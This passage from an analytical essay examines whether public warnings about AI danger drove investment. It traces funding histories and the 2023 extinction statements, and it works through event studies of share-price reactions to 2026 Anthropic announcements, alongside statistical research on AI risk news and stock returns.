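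Both investors probably chose Anthropic because its founders took the danger seriously. But investors without that worry were funding similar companies at the time. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and did not present itself as a response to extinction risk, raised $125 million in February 2022. Experienced language-model researchers could evidently raise large sums without warning of danger. For Anthropic, the warning may have influenced who invested and how much, and it surely contributed to the company's founding, since its founders would otherwise have had less reason to leave.

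### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, more than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Kevin Scott and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

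Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for people who had expressed such fears only in private. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said the signatories were bluffing, like a man in a quarrel who shouts "hold me back!", although he told Popular Science that most of them meant well. An editorial in Nature argued that the spectre of all-powerful AI makes nations compete to develop it, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

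Investment did rise steeply that year. The order of events shows why it is hard to credit the warnings.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 24 May 2023 | Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, forecasts quarterly sales about 50% above what analysts expected |
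| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement, and Nvidia's market value passes $1 trillion |
| 25 September 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic |

Nvidia's shares jumped by about a quarter on its sales forecast five days before 30 May, so the events of that day are weak evidence that fear of extinction made it a trillion-dollar company. Cloud companies were buying chips because people were using chatbots. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Microsoft had also made its largest commitment by then.

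These dates fit the explanation that Swoboda and colleagues prefer, in which ChatGPT set off the investment and the worry came later. The pause letter named GPT-4 because GPT-4 had just come out and impressed people. If the technology prompted both the investment and the worry, they would appear together even if neither affected the other. In that case, withholding the warnings would not have reduced the investment.

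Some companies that dismissed the danger of AI also raised or spent large sums on it. In June 2023 the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million when it was about four weeks old and had no product. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later compared belief in AGI to belief in God and said he believed in neither. Meta spent billions on AI chips while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, ridiculed fears of extinction. If warnings had been a major source of the boom, companies that rejected them should have found it harder to raise money.

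Some investors may still have heard of GPT-4 only because of the letter, and others may have invested less because of it. It did not deter Musk, who signed it in the same month that he registered xAI. The company raised $6 billion the following year.

### Race rhetoric and Aschenbrenner's fund

A government can respond to a warning by funding AI so that another country doesn't get there first. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages open deliberation and may start the race it describes. In a real race, developers would be tempted to neglect safety and countries would be more likely to come into conflict. The winner might then hold too much power over everyone else. The paper is an argument about risks and does not measure how much money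 race rhetoric has attracted.

People can warn about an AI race without recommending one. Fortune (2025) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the pursuit of AGI "a race towards the edge of a cliff" and said that even the chief executives taking part thought the winner might well cause human extinction. A legislator who believes this has no reason to want their country to win.

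OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 from its team working on the control of AI systems far smarter than people. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AGI might arrive and what the United States stood to lose by falling behind, and launched a hedge fund with the same name. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), the fullest account of this, describes researchers who felt that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. "They basically think he sold out," one former OpenAI researcher told Goldman.

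The connection between the essay and investment is unusually well documented. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor, told Goldman that he found the paper "provocative", and he put his own money into the fund. Aschenbrenner told an interviewer that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". But some of his backers knew him before the essay. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and the investor Nat Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Duncan was impressed by an insider's view of where the technology was going, which Aschenbrenner could have offered without mentioning danger.

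The fund's size is a poor measure of the essay's influence because much of the fund's growth clearly came from rising share prices. It managed over $1.5 billion in October 2025. By June 2026 it had passed $20 billion and had gained more than 1,000% since its launch, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. A gain of 1,000% turns $1 into $11, so if investors had deposited all their money at launch, they would have needed to put in only about $1.8 billion to reach $20 billion. Later deposits had less time to grow, so the true figure is probably higher.

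Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares when chip shares fell sharply in July 2026. Its assets dropped from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion within the month, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). The fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm.

The latest reported total for the fund is the $10 billion from the end of July, and its present size may be quite different. In a letter of 24 November, Aschenbrenner said the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* notes that those results don't include the fall in AI shares in October. The fund is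 taking no new money for now.

Much of this money never reached an AI developer. A hedge fund that buys listed shares usually pays another shareholder, and the company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. The money the fund spent on its stake in Anthropic, its largest private holding before Anthropic listed its shares, is more likely to have paid for new models.

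Aschenbrenner's influence on governments is harder to trace. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, expected a general or a national security official to read the essay and say, "This requires action." He later worried that people in Washington who wanted to accelerate AI regardless of the consequences would use it whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. The US government didn't follow all of Aschenbrenner's advice. He had warned against building the most important computing centres in the Gulf, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Dubach recounts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that in November 2025 the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The administration may have shared the essay's sense of urgency and ignored its security advice, or it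 may have wanted the sales for reasons unrelated to the essay.

The Manhattan Project, to which both Altman and Aschenbrenner appealed, also began with a warning. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. The letter brought the subject to Roosevelt's attention, but the first American grant that followed was $6,000. Large sums came only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

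### Warnings that led to limits

Warnings have also produced rules and institutions. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt AI models. That same month the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". In June the government made him the taskforce's chair, and under him it turned to testing models for dangerous abilities. It became the AI Safety Institute in November and is now the AI Security Institute. Hogarth's warning seems to have helped move public money from promoting AI to testing it, although he was an investor in AI companies.

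Other measures followed quickly. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that outsiders would test their systems before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. At a summit in Britain days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents.

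ChatGPT is a rival explanation for these measures too, since politicians would have wanted to act on a product with 100 million users even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before either statement. But laws and declarations usually come with stated reasons, which in several of these cases include catastrophic risks that hardly any chatbot users had experienced. Investors rarely publish their reasons, so historians will find it easier to trace a warning's effect on laws than on share purchases, even if the effect on investment was larger.

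Some of the limits were also weak or brief. Companies could break their promises to the White House without a legal penalty, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed a stricter bill before signing the 2025 law. The warnings of 2023 did not lead to a ban, so an investor who stayed out of AI because they expected one would have been wrong.

Thiel's first investment, the donations to OpenAI's nonprofit and the first two funding rounds at Anthropic come to about $840 million. That is about a thirtieth of the $25.2 billion that generative AI companies raised in 2023 alone, and fear did not motivate all of it. But early money can matter far more than its size suggests if the company would not have existed without it. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that fear of AI can lead people to fund and build it. These histories can't show how much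 smaller the industry would be if nobody had warned about AI, because each happened only once.

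## Share prices after three safety announcements in 2026

If a warning makes a listed company look more valuable, its share price should rise when investors hear the warning. But share prices also move every day for unrelated reasons. An event study can subtract some of that movement.

### How an event study works

The researcher collects a share's daily returns over several months before the announcement, along with the returns of an index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies. She then fits a straight line to them:

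expected return = a + b × market return

Here a is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and b measures how strongly the share follows the market. (This b has no connection with the chance of a ban in the earlier worked example.) A share with a b of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. The abnormal return is whatever the line fails to predict:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

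If that share rises 4% on a day when the market rises 1%, and a is zero, its abnormal return is 4% − 1.5% = 2.5%.

Some investors react late, and others may hear the news early. Researchers therefore often add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement to get the *cumulative abnormal return*. A share with abnormal returns of −4%, +3% and +0.5% on three successive days has a cumulative abnormal return of −0.5%, so looking only at the first day would exaggerate the effect of the news.

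An abnormal return also has to be large compared with the share's ordinary ups and downs. If a share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, meaning they are typically about 2% away from zero, chance alone will push them beyond 4% in either direction on roughly one day in twenty. Measuring over more days catches slower reactions but also adds noise. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so the equivalent threshold over four days is 8%.

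The subtraction removes only the price movement that the share has in common with the market. If the company has other news on the same day, or if that day's economic news affects it more than most companies, the abnormal return includes those effects too.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April, after word of it had leaked in March. The company said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that this model was too dangerous for general release. Capital Brief, an Australian business publication, called the statement about danger "a lovely piece of marketing copy, if you can get it". It reported that only about 40 organisations would get access, through a programme called Project Glasswing that was meant to help them repair their software first.

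Two days later, investors sold shares in software and cybersecurity companies. The table lists the price falls reported in CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

| Company | Change on Thursday 9 April | Named as a Glasswing partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snowflake | −11.8% | No |
| Zscaler | −11.4% | No |
| Cloudflare | −8.6% | No |
| ServiceNow | −7.9% | No |
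| CrowdStrike | −7.5% | Yes |
| SentinelOne | −5.4% | No |
| Palo Alto Networks | −3.9% | Yes |

The main market indexes rose that day, so any share that normally moves with the market would have been expected to rise too. Its abnormal return was therefore somewhat worse than the fall shown in the table.

CRN picked well-known companies whose shares had fallen sharply, so its figures probably exaggerate the fall across the whole industry. The sell-off also came two days after the announcement, and an event study would also count the price changes on Tuesday and Wednesday. Some investors may have sold in March, when the news leaked, and April's price changes would not include their reaction.

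Still, falls of this size in a rising market are hard to attribute to chance, and CRN cited reports from Reuters and Barron's attributing them to Mythos. Investors seem to have believed what Anthropic said about the model's abilities. They may have sold because an AI that finds flaws could do work that customers now pay security companies for, or because it could help attackers exploit flaws in a software company's own products. CRN's account better supports the explanation that investors feared AI would disrupt these businesses. Shares in the two named partners fell by 5.7% on average and those in the other five by 9%. This is consistent with investors valuing early access, but seven shares are too few to establish it.

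Investors seem to have reacted strongly to what Mythos could do, but it's less clear that its danger contributed much to the April fall. CRN noted that new capabilities from Anthropic and other AI companies had shaken investors repeatedly in recent months, and Capital Brief called the April fall "another pounding". If announcements without warnings produced similar falls, then investors were reacting to the model's capabilities and would probably have sold even if Anthropic had presented Mythos as an ordinary product.

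For at least two of the companies, the losses didn't last. Cloudflare closed at $193.15 on 9 April and Palo Alto Networks at $166.99. By the close on 30 November they stood at $329.63 and $404.33, according to 24/7 Wall St., so Cloudflare had gained 71% and Palo Alto 142%. Investors who sold in April because AI would make these companies obsolete had either changed their minds or sold to people who disagreed. (Later events also bear on whether Anthropic was right about the danger, which is a separate question from the share price.)

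Anthropic had no listed shares in April. The prices show who lost from the announcement, but they can't show whether Anthropic gained.

### The call for a slowdown in September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, when New York's stock exchanges were closed, so investors had until Monday 14 September to think about it.

Nvidia closed down 3.36% on Monday. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 5.86%, and Marvell fell 7.32% (정, 2026, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*). The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%, and more of its stocks rose than fell (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*).

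Shares in some of the biggest spenders on AI rose. During the morning, Alphabet gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell 1.6% (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). The gains seem to have grown by the close, when the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta was up 2.79% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026).

Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained to Roytburg that Nvidia earns its money when other companies build data centres. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building them. If progress slows, they can stop building, save the money, and keep earning from the data centres they already have. Luria compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow rose. David Wagner, a portfolio manager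 at Aptus Capital Advisors, made a similar point in 刘's *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (2026). He said that slower growth in AI spending might reduce profits but would leave companies with more cash, which gives some support to their valuations.

The technology analyst Dan Ives disagreed that spending was in danger. He wrote on X that Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. China wasn't slowing down, and the Chinese developer Z.AI had just raised another $5 billion.

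Meta's rise fits both accounts, since Meta could gain by saving money or by catching up. The chipmakers' fall fits only Luria's, because under Ives's account someone would keep buying chips. But Luria also doubted that a slowdown was coming. He said the companies had announced no halt to training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". So both analysts could have thought that investors who sold chip shares were overreacting.

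### Nvidia's abnormal return on 14 September

Suppose a is zero and b is 1.8 for Nvidia. The 1.8 is an assumption, chosen because Nvidia's share price usually moves more than the market.

- Expected return: 0 + 1.8 × (−0.48%) = −0.86%
- Abnormal return: −3.36% − (−0.86%) = −2.50%

Given how much the market fell that day, about a quarter of Nvidia's fall was therefore to be expected. The choice of b matters little here because the market hardly moved. The abnormal return is −2.9% if b is 1 and −2.2% if b is 2.5.

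Nvidia is also so large that a fall in its share price pulls the index down. If it makes up 8% of the S&P 500, to pick a round figure, its fall took about 0.27 percentage points off the index, more than half of the day's decline. Subtracting the market's return therefore removes part of the effect being measured, so −2.5% probably understates it.

Even so, −2.5% is not extraordinary for one company on one day. If Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a fall at least that large happens by chance on about one day in ten. The chip index's fall is harder to attribute to chance, since the same b gives it an abnormal return of −5%. But 2026 was a volatile year for chip shares. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger fall around the start of July, when investors were moving money from chips into software. *Semiconductor stocks just had their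 worst week since 2020* (Amir, 2026) describes a week in June.

Several other things happened on 14 September:

- The price of Brent crude oil rose 1% to $105.68 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut down an important pipeline.
- The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which affects the cost of borrowing throughout the economy, passed 5% for the first time since October 2023.
- Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week at about 90%.
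- Altman had said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public.

Expensive oil and high interest rates hurt most companies, and the market return reflects much of that effect. They may hurt AI companies more, because data centres are expensive and many builders borrow to pay for them. But that doesn't explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose while the companies that supply them fell. This split between buyers and sellers of chips is better evidence than the size of Nvidia's fall that investors were thinking about a slowdown.

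Altman's remark is a more serious confounder for SoftBank, a Japanese company and major investor in OpenAI, whose shares fell 10.7% in Tokyo. A delayed sale means SoftBank waits longer for its money, whether or not anyone slows down AI.

The chipmakers soon recovered. International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026) reported that AMD, which had fallen 4.4% on Monday, was up 3.48% early on Tuesday. Together, the two moves come to about −0.9%, before any adjustment for the market. Three weeks later, on 6 October, Nvidia's shares reached a record high. Perhaps investors had come to agree with Luria that nobody was really slowing down.

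### The autumn selloff and Anthropic's flotation

AI shares fell steeply from that peak. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that between 6 October and 20 November Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the S&P 500 lost 11.6%. With b at 1.8, the market's decline would account for a fall of about 21%, which is less than half of Nvidia's loss.

Investors had many reasons to sell. By mid-October they were worried that the AI boom could not last, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings*. Borrowing became harder and more expensive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a scandal, and American regulators were reportedly looking into the company's accounts. In the November elections, voters supported local bans on new data centres, and the Democrats, who might regulate the industry more strictly,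 won large victories. Fear of restrictions therefore contributed to the selloff, but that fear arose from the elections and was more about data centres than human extinction.

Anthropic went public during this period. It priced its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, including SpaceX's $75 billion offering in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed 17% above the offer price, while the S&P 500 fell 2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). The shares fell 8.5% the next day.

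Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document describing the company to potential shareholders, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, called this a striking admission for a company that wants shareholders' trust. The record share sale shows that a company can issue such a warning and still raise an enormous sum, but not that the warning helped. A prospectus has to disclose risks, and this one also showed buyers how fast the company's revenue was growing. The sale valued Anthropic at over $1.3 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that people had once expected.

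### The training delay in November

On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. In the same essay, he called for mandatory testing of AI models and a law blocking the training or use of models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

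Anthropic's chief executive told shareholders that the company's next product would be late and asked the government for stricter rules. The company's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, and closed at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It was their best day since the company went public, and it added about $190 billion to the company's value.

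The rise looks different beside the prices before and after it.

| Date | Price of an Anthropic share | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | Close on the first day of trading |
| 20 November | $88.91 | Close, after the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.3% |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest point |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Close on the last trading day before the announcement |
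| 30 November | $106.45 | Close after Amodei announced the delay |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Record close |

The shares gained about $47 between the low point and the record. About $18 of that came before Amodei announced anything, and another $14.59 in the three days after. On Friday 27 November alone, the shares rose about 11% in a general rally after Thanksgiving, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price*.

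The wider market's recovery explains very little of Monday's rise. The S&P 500 gained 0.65%, so with b at 1.8 the expected return is 1.2% and the abnormal return is 14.7%. Even a b of 4 would leave more than 13%. But Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, too few to estimate b properly or to know what an ordinary day looked like for them, and those six days were turbulent.

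One reason for this is that few of the shares were available to trade, as *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, pointed out. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the flotation, roughly 7% of the company. When so few shares are for sale, a modest increase in demand can raise the price sharply.

The S&P 500 is also a poor guide to how technology shares moved that day. The Associated Press's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported rises of 10.6% for Seagate Technology and 10.1% for Western Digital. Both companies make data storage, and neither had delayed an AI model. Investors were returning to AI shares that had become cheap. Anthropic's shares had been below their offer price only days earlier, so some buyers were probably attracted by the low price there too.

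### The encryption rumours

The most important confounder is a rumour in the AI industry over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption, which keeps bank payments and private messages secret. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), published by a German finance site more than three hours before trading began in New York, connected the rising share price with a cryptic post by one of Anthropic's security engineers. During the day, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) attributed most of the jump to this and didn't mention the delay.

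Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, instead linked the rise to the delay. She wrote that the shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened, following Amodei's announcement. Even if the delay caused all of that, more than half of the day's gain came later. Investors usually react quickly to a company's published statement, so the later gain more likely came from the encryption news or the general rally.

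Security companies' share prices help distinguish between these explanations. Four of the security stocks that had fallen in April rose sharply on 30 November, as 정 reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026).

| Company | 9 April | 30 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | −8.6% | +11.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −3.9% | +10.1% |
| Zscaler | −11.4% | +8.8% |
| CrowdStrike | −7.5% | +8.3% |

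A weakness in encryption is a better reason than a six-week delay at Anthropic to pay 10% more for Palo Alto Networks, because customers would have to pay someone to replace the encryption. Investors were therefore certainly paying attention to the encryption story, and it would be odd if they had applied it to Palo Alto and not to Anthropic.

Anthropic published the research that evening, and it was much less alarming than the rumours. Otto explained in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that it only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards and posed no practical risk to today's security. Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (2026) that the shares were still holding their gains on Tuesday morning, and by Thursday they had set a record. If the rumour alone had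 driven the price up, it should have dropped on Tuesday.

This is some evidence that the rise had another cause, which could have been the delay. 정 reported that some in the market thought the new safety measures had increased trust in the company, which would be an example of the reputation mechanism. But the milder finding was still impressive research, and investors may have been content with it. They also had a new reason to buy that week. Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq 100, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), and funds that track that index have to buy the stocks in it.

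The delay does not appear to have damaged Anthropic's share price, but one day's trading is a poor measure of how much it cost the company.

### Who stood to gain or lose

The reactions make more sense when one asks whose profits each announcement threatened.

| Announcement | Who seemed likely to lose | Who seemed likely to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April | Companies whose work an AI might do, or whose software it might break | Anthropic, which had no share price |
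| Call for a slowdown, September | Companies that sell chips to AI developers | Companies that buy chips, and rivals with time to catch up |
| Training delay, November | Anthropic, if customers went elsewhere while they waited | Rivals, or Anthropic if the delay made people trust it |

In April and September, shares mostly moved as this table would predict. In November, Anthropic had the most to lose from its own delay, yet its shares rose more than almost any other company's. Investors may have valued the promise of safety, or they may have thought a six-week delay hardly mattered and bought for other reasons. Alphabet, which competes with Anthropic, rose 7.4%, but this doesn't settle the question, because investors could have expected rivals to gain from the delay or wanted AI shares in general that day.

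In both April and November, investors heard that Anthropic's AI had found weaknesses in the systems that protect computers. They sold shares in security companies in April but bought them in November, which is a reason to doubt any simple rule about how such announcements affect share prices.

### Does danger sell?

The September case is evidence against the charge that warnings advertise AI, at least for chipmakers. Nvidia's shares fell after Amodei warned about a swarm of agents, although Nvidia should have been among the first to benefit if such warnings promoted AI in general. The warning was a powerful capability signal, but the restriction signal was presumably stronger because Amodei also asked the industry to slow down. The effect was gone within weeks, and Nvidia's share price doesn't show how the warning affected Anthropic, which might have become more attractive to private investors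 on the same day.

In April, investors believed that a model was both dangerous and very capable, and they moved a great deal of money because of that belief. This supports one step in the argument that safety warnings work as advertising, which is that a warning leads people to believe a model is capable. The last step is that this belief brings more investment to the company that gave the warning. Share prices provide no evidence for that step because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares.

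Of these episodes, the encryption rumour comes closest to a case of danger attracting investors. Tangermann thought that alarmed investors had bought Anthropic's shares because it might have built something that could "bring the web to its knees". But he inferred their motives from the price, and they were responding to a rumour about a discovery. Anthropic hadn't warned anyone. An investor who bought for this reason was paying for a capability, as they might if they heard that a drug company had found a cure.

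A researcher would need pairs of announcements about equally capable models, one with a warning and one without, to separate the warning's effect on share prices from the effect of the model's capability. Three days in one year can't provide those pairs. These three days also drew attention partly because prices moved so much. Warnings that left share prices unchanged made no headlines in the financial press, so looking only at famous cases will overstate how much warnings move prices.

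Share prices respond only to surprises. Amodei has warned about AI for years, and investors who already believed him had no reason to trade when he repeated himself. A reputation built slowly over a decade could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to Anthropic without producing an abnormal return.

The remaining problem is noise, which more cases would reduce. Suppose that warnings raise the shares of AI companies by 1% on average, and that abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%. The average of three independent cases would have a standard error of about 1.7%, which is larger than the effect. A researcher would need about 36 cases for a 1% effect to be two standard errors from zero.

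## Statistical studies of risk news, AI failures and share prices

Researchers can look beyond a handful of famous announcements by studying years of newspaper articles. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) took the 387,051 articles that the Wall Street Journal published between 2016 and 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI, such as "chatbot", and a word for risk, such as "danger" or "crisis". These made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025.

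### From articles to share returns

Shen then tested whether shares that move with this news earn different returns from other shares.

1. A program grouped words that tend to appear in the same articles and produced 18 topics. Shen read 20 articles from each and dropped four topics in which fewer than five of them discussed a harm from AI.
2. Shen compared the vocabulary of the other 14 topics with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that divides the risks of AI into seven domains. Four domains matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.
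3. For each of these four, Shen built a daily index that rises when the Journal publishes more about it. Shen predicted each day's index from the previous day's and kept only the error, because investors should already have allowed for anything predictable.
4. Shen measured how closely each company's shares had followed these surprises over the previous three months, after allowing for the market's movement and other common influences.
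5. At the end of each month, Shen ranked the shares by this sensitivity and calculated what an investor would earn over the next month by buying the top fifth and betting against the bottom fifth.

The last step relies on an idea from finance that investors pay less for shares that do badly when conditions are already bad, and the lower price gives buyers a higher average return later. If investors learn something important about general conditions from a kind of AI news, shares that follow that news closely should earn a different average return from shares that don't.

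Of the four indexes, only the misinformation index gave a reliable result in this test. After adjustment for other influences, the top fifth earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the bottom fifth, or 6% to 7% a year.

The evidence for even this one result is mixed. Before the adjustment, the difference was 0.43% a month, which could easily be chance. A second method, which uses every share instead of only the top and bottom fifths, gave a significant result in all 30 versions that Shen tried. But these versions reuse the same articles and many of the same months, so they are far from 30 separate confirmations. When Shen remeasured the shares' sensitivities in the month after each ranking, the gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups had shrunk to about a twentieth of its original size, so most of the differences in sensitivity used for the ranking were probably noise.

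### Policy news in the misinformation index

The misinformation index is mostly about policy. It is built from a single topic, whose articles cover elections, government, AI regulation and online platforms. Its peaks coincided with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the declaration at the 2023 summit in Britain.

Shen concludes that a jump in the index usually means the rules for AI have become clearer. If policy news usually frightened investors, shares that rose on it would act as insurance, and investors would accept a lower return on them, as they do for AI shares in Chen's model. These shares earned a higher return instead. They also tended to belong to fast-growing companies, which have more to gain from knowing the rules. But Shen didn't measure clarity directly, and a new executive order can start years of argument about what it requires.

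Shen's results are weak evidence on whether talk of extinction moves investors. The sample included articles about it, such as one headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". But none of the 14 topics matched the closest domain, system safety and failures, strongly enough to produce an index. The program may have spread such articles across topics about policy, technology companies and war. Shen therefore never tested this kind of news, so the results don't show that it has no effect.

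The results fit the idea that investors care about danger mainly when it leads to rules. If so, the prospect of restrictions would matter more to them in a warning than the description of the catastrophe. However, the misinformation result also appears when Shen uses only the years before ChatGPT, so the extinction statements of 2023 can't have produced it. A higher average return over many months also doesn't show whether prices rose or fell on the day of the news.

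*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) found an effect where Shen found none. It compared companies with high and low ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, over the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Among companies whose productivity AI was equally likely to affect, the shares of those with low scores lagged by 4 percentage points. The difference came mainly from scores for social matters, particularly data privacy and security.

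If Ceccarelli and Wang are right, investors realized without needing a warning that a capable new product was also risky. Their study is one of the few that try to separate fear of AI from hope about it, but it covers a single event, and companies with high and low ESG scores differ in many other ways.

### Announcements that a company is investing in AI

Companies often announce investments in AI, usually without mentioning danger. These announcements provide a baseline for how investors respond to talk about AI. Lui, Lee and Ngai studied 67 of them in early work on the subject. *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti, 2025) covers large British companies, and *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) covers large companies across Europe.

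| Study | Announcements | Average effect on the share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lui and colleagues | 67, by 42 listed companies | −1.77% on the day |
| Kurter and Bhatti | 138, by 53 companies, 2019–2023 | +0.114% on the day, not significant |
| Keil and colleagues | 526, 2015–2024 | −0.176% over three days |

Announcing an investment in AI has not reliably raised a company's share price. Keil and colleagues found that investors reacted less negatively when the company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists, or announced the investment after ChatGPT's release. Investors seem to discount vague enthusiasm and may also discount vague alarm.

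These companies were mostly buying AI, though, and a buyer's costs are more certain than its benefits. Investors might respond better to a company that sells AI.

### New models and what they can do

Share prices respond to the release of powerful AI models. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely each company's share price followed growth in AI use, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. When a leading developer released a model, the shares that followed AI use most closely gained 1.7% more over five days than those that followed it least. After adjustment for other influences, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Releases by less advanced developers had smaller effects.

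Outside the weeks of these releases, the most exposed shares still gained about 0.34% a week more than the least exposed. To check whether public excitement explained the overall pattern, Borri and colleagues controlled for Google searches for AI, and the pattern remained just as strong. Their data run from January 2024 to April 2026, so they cover a boom but not the drop in AI shares in autumn 2026.

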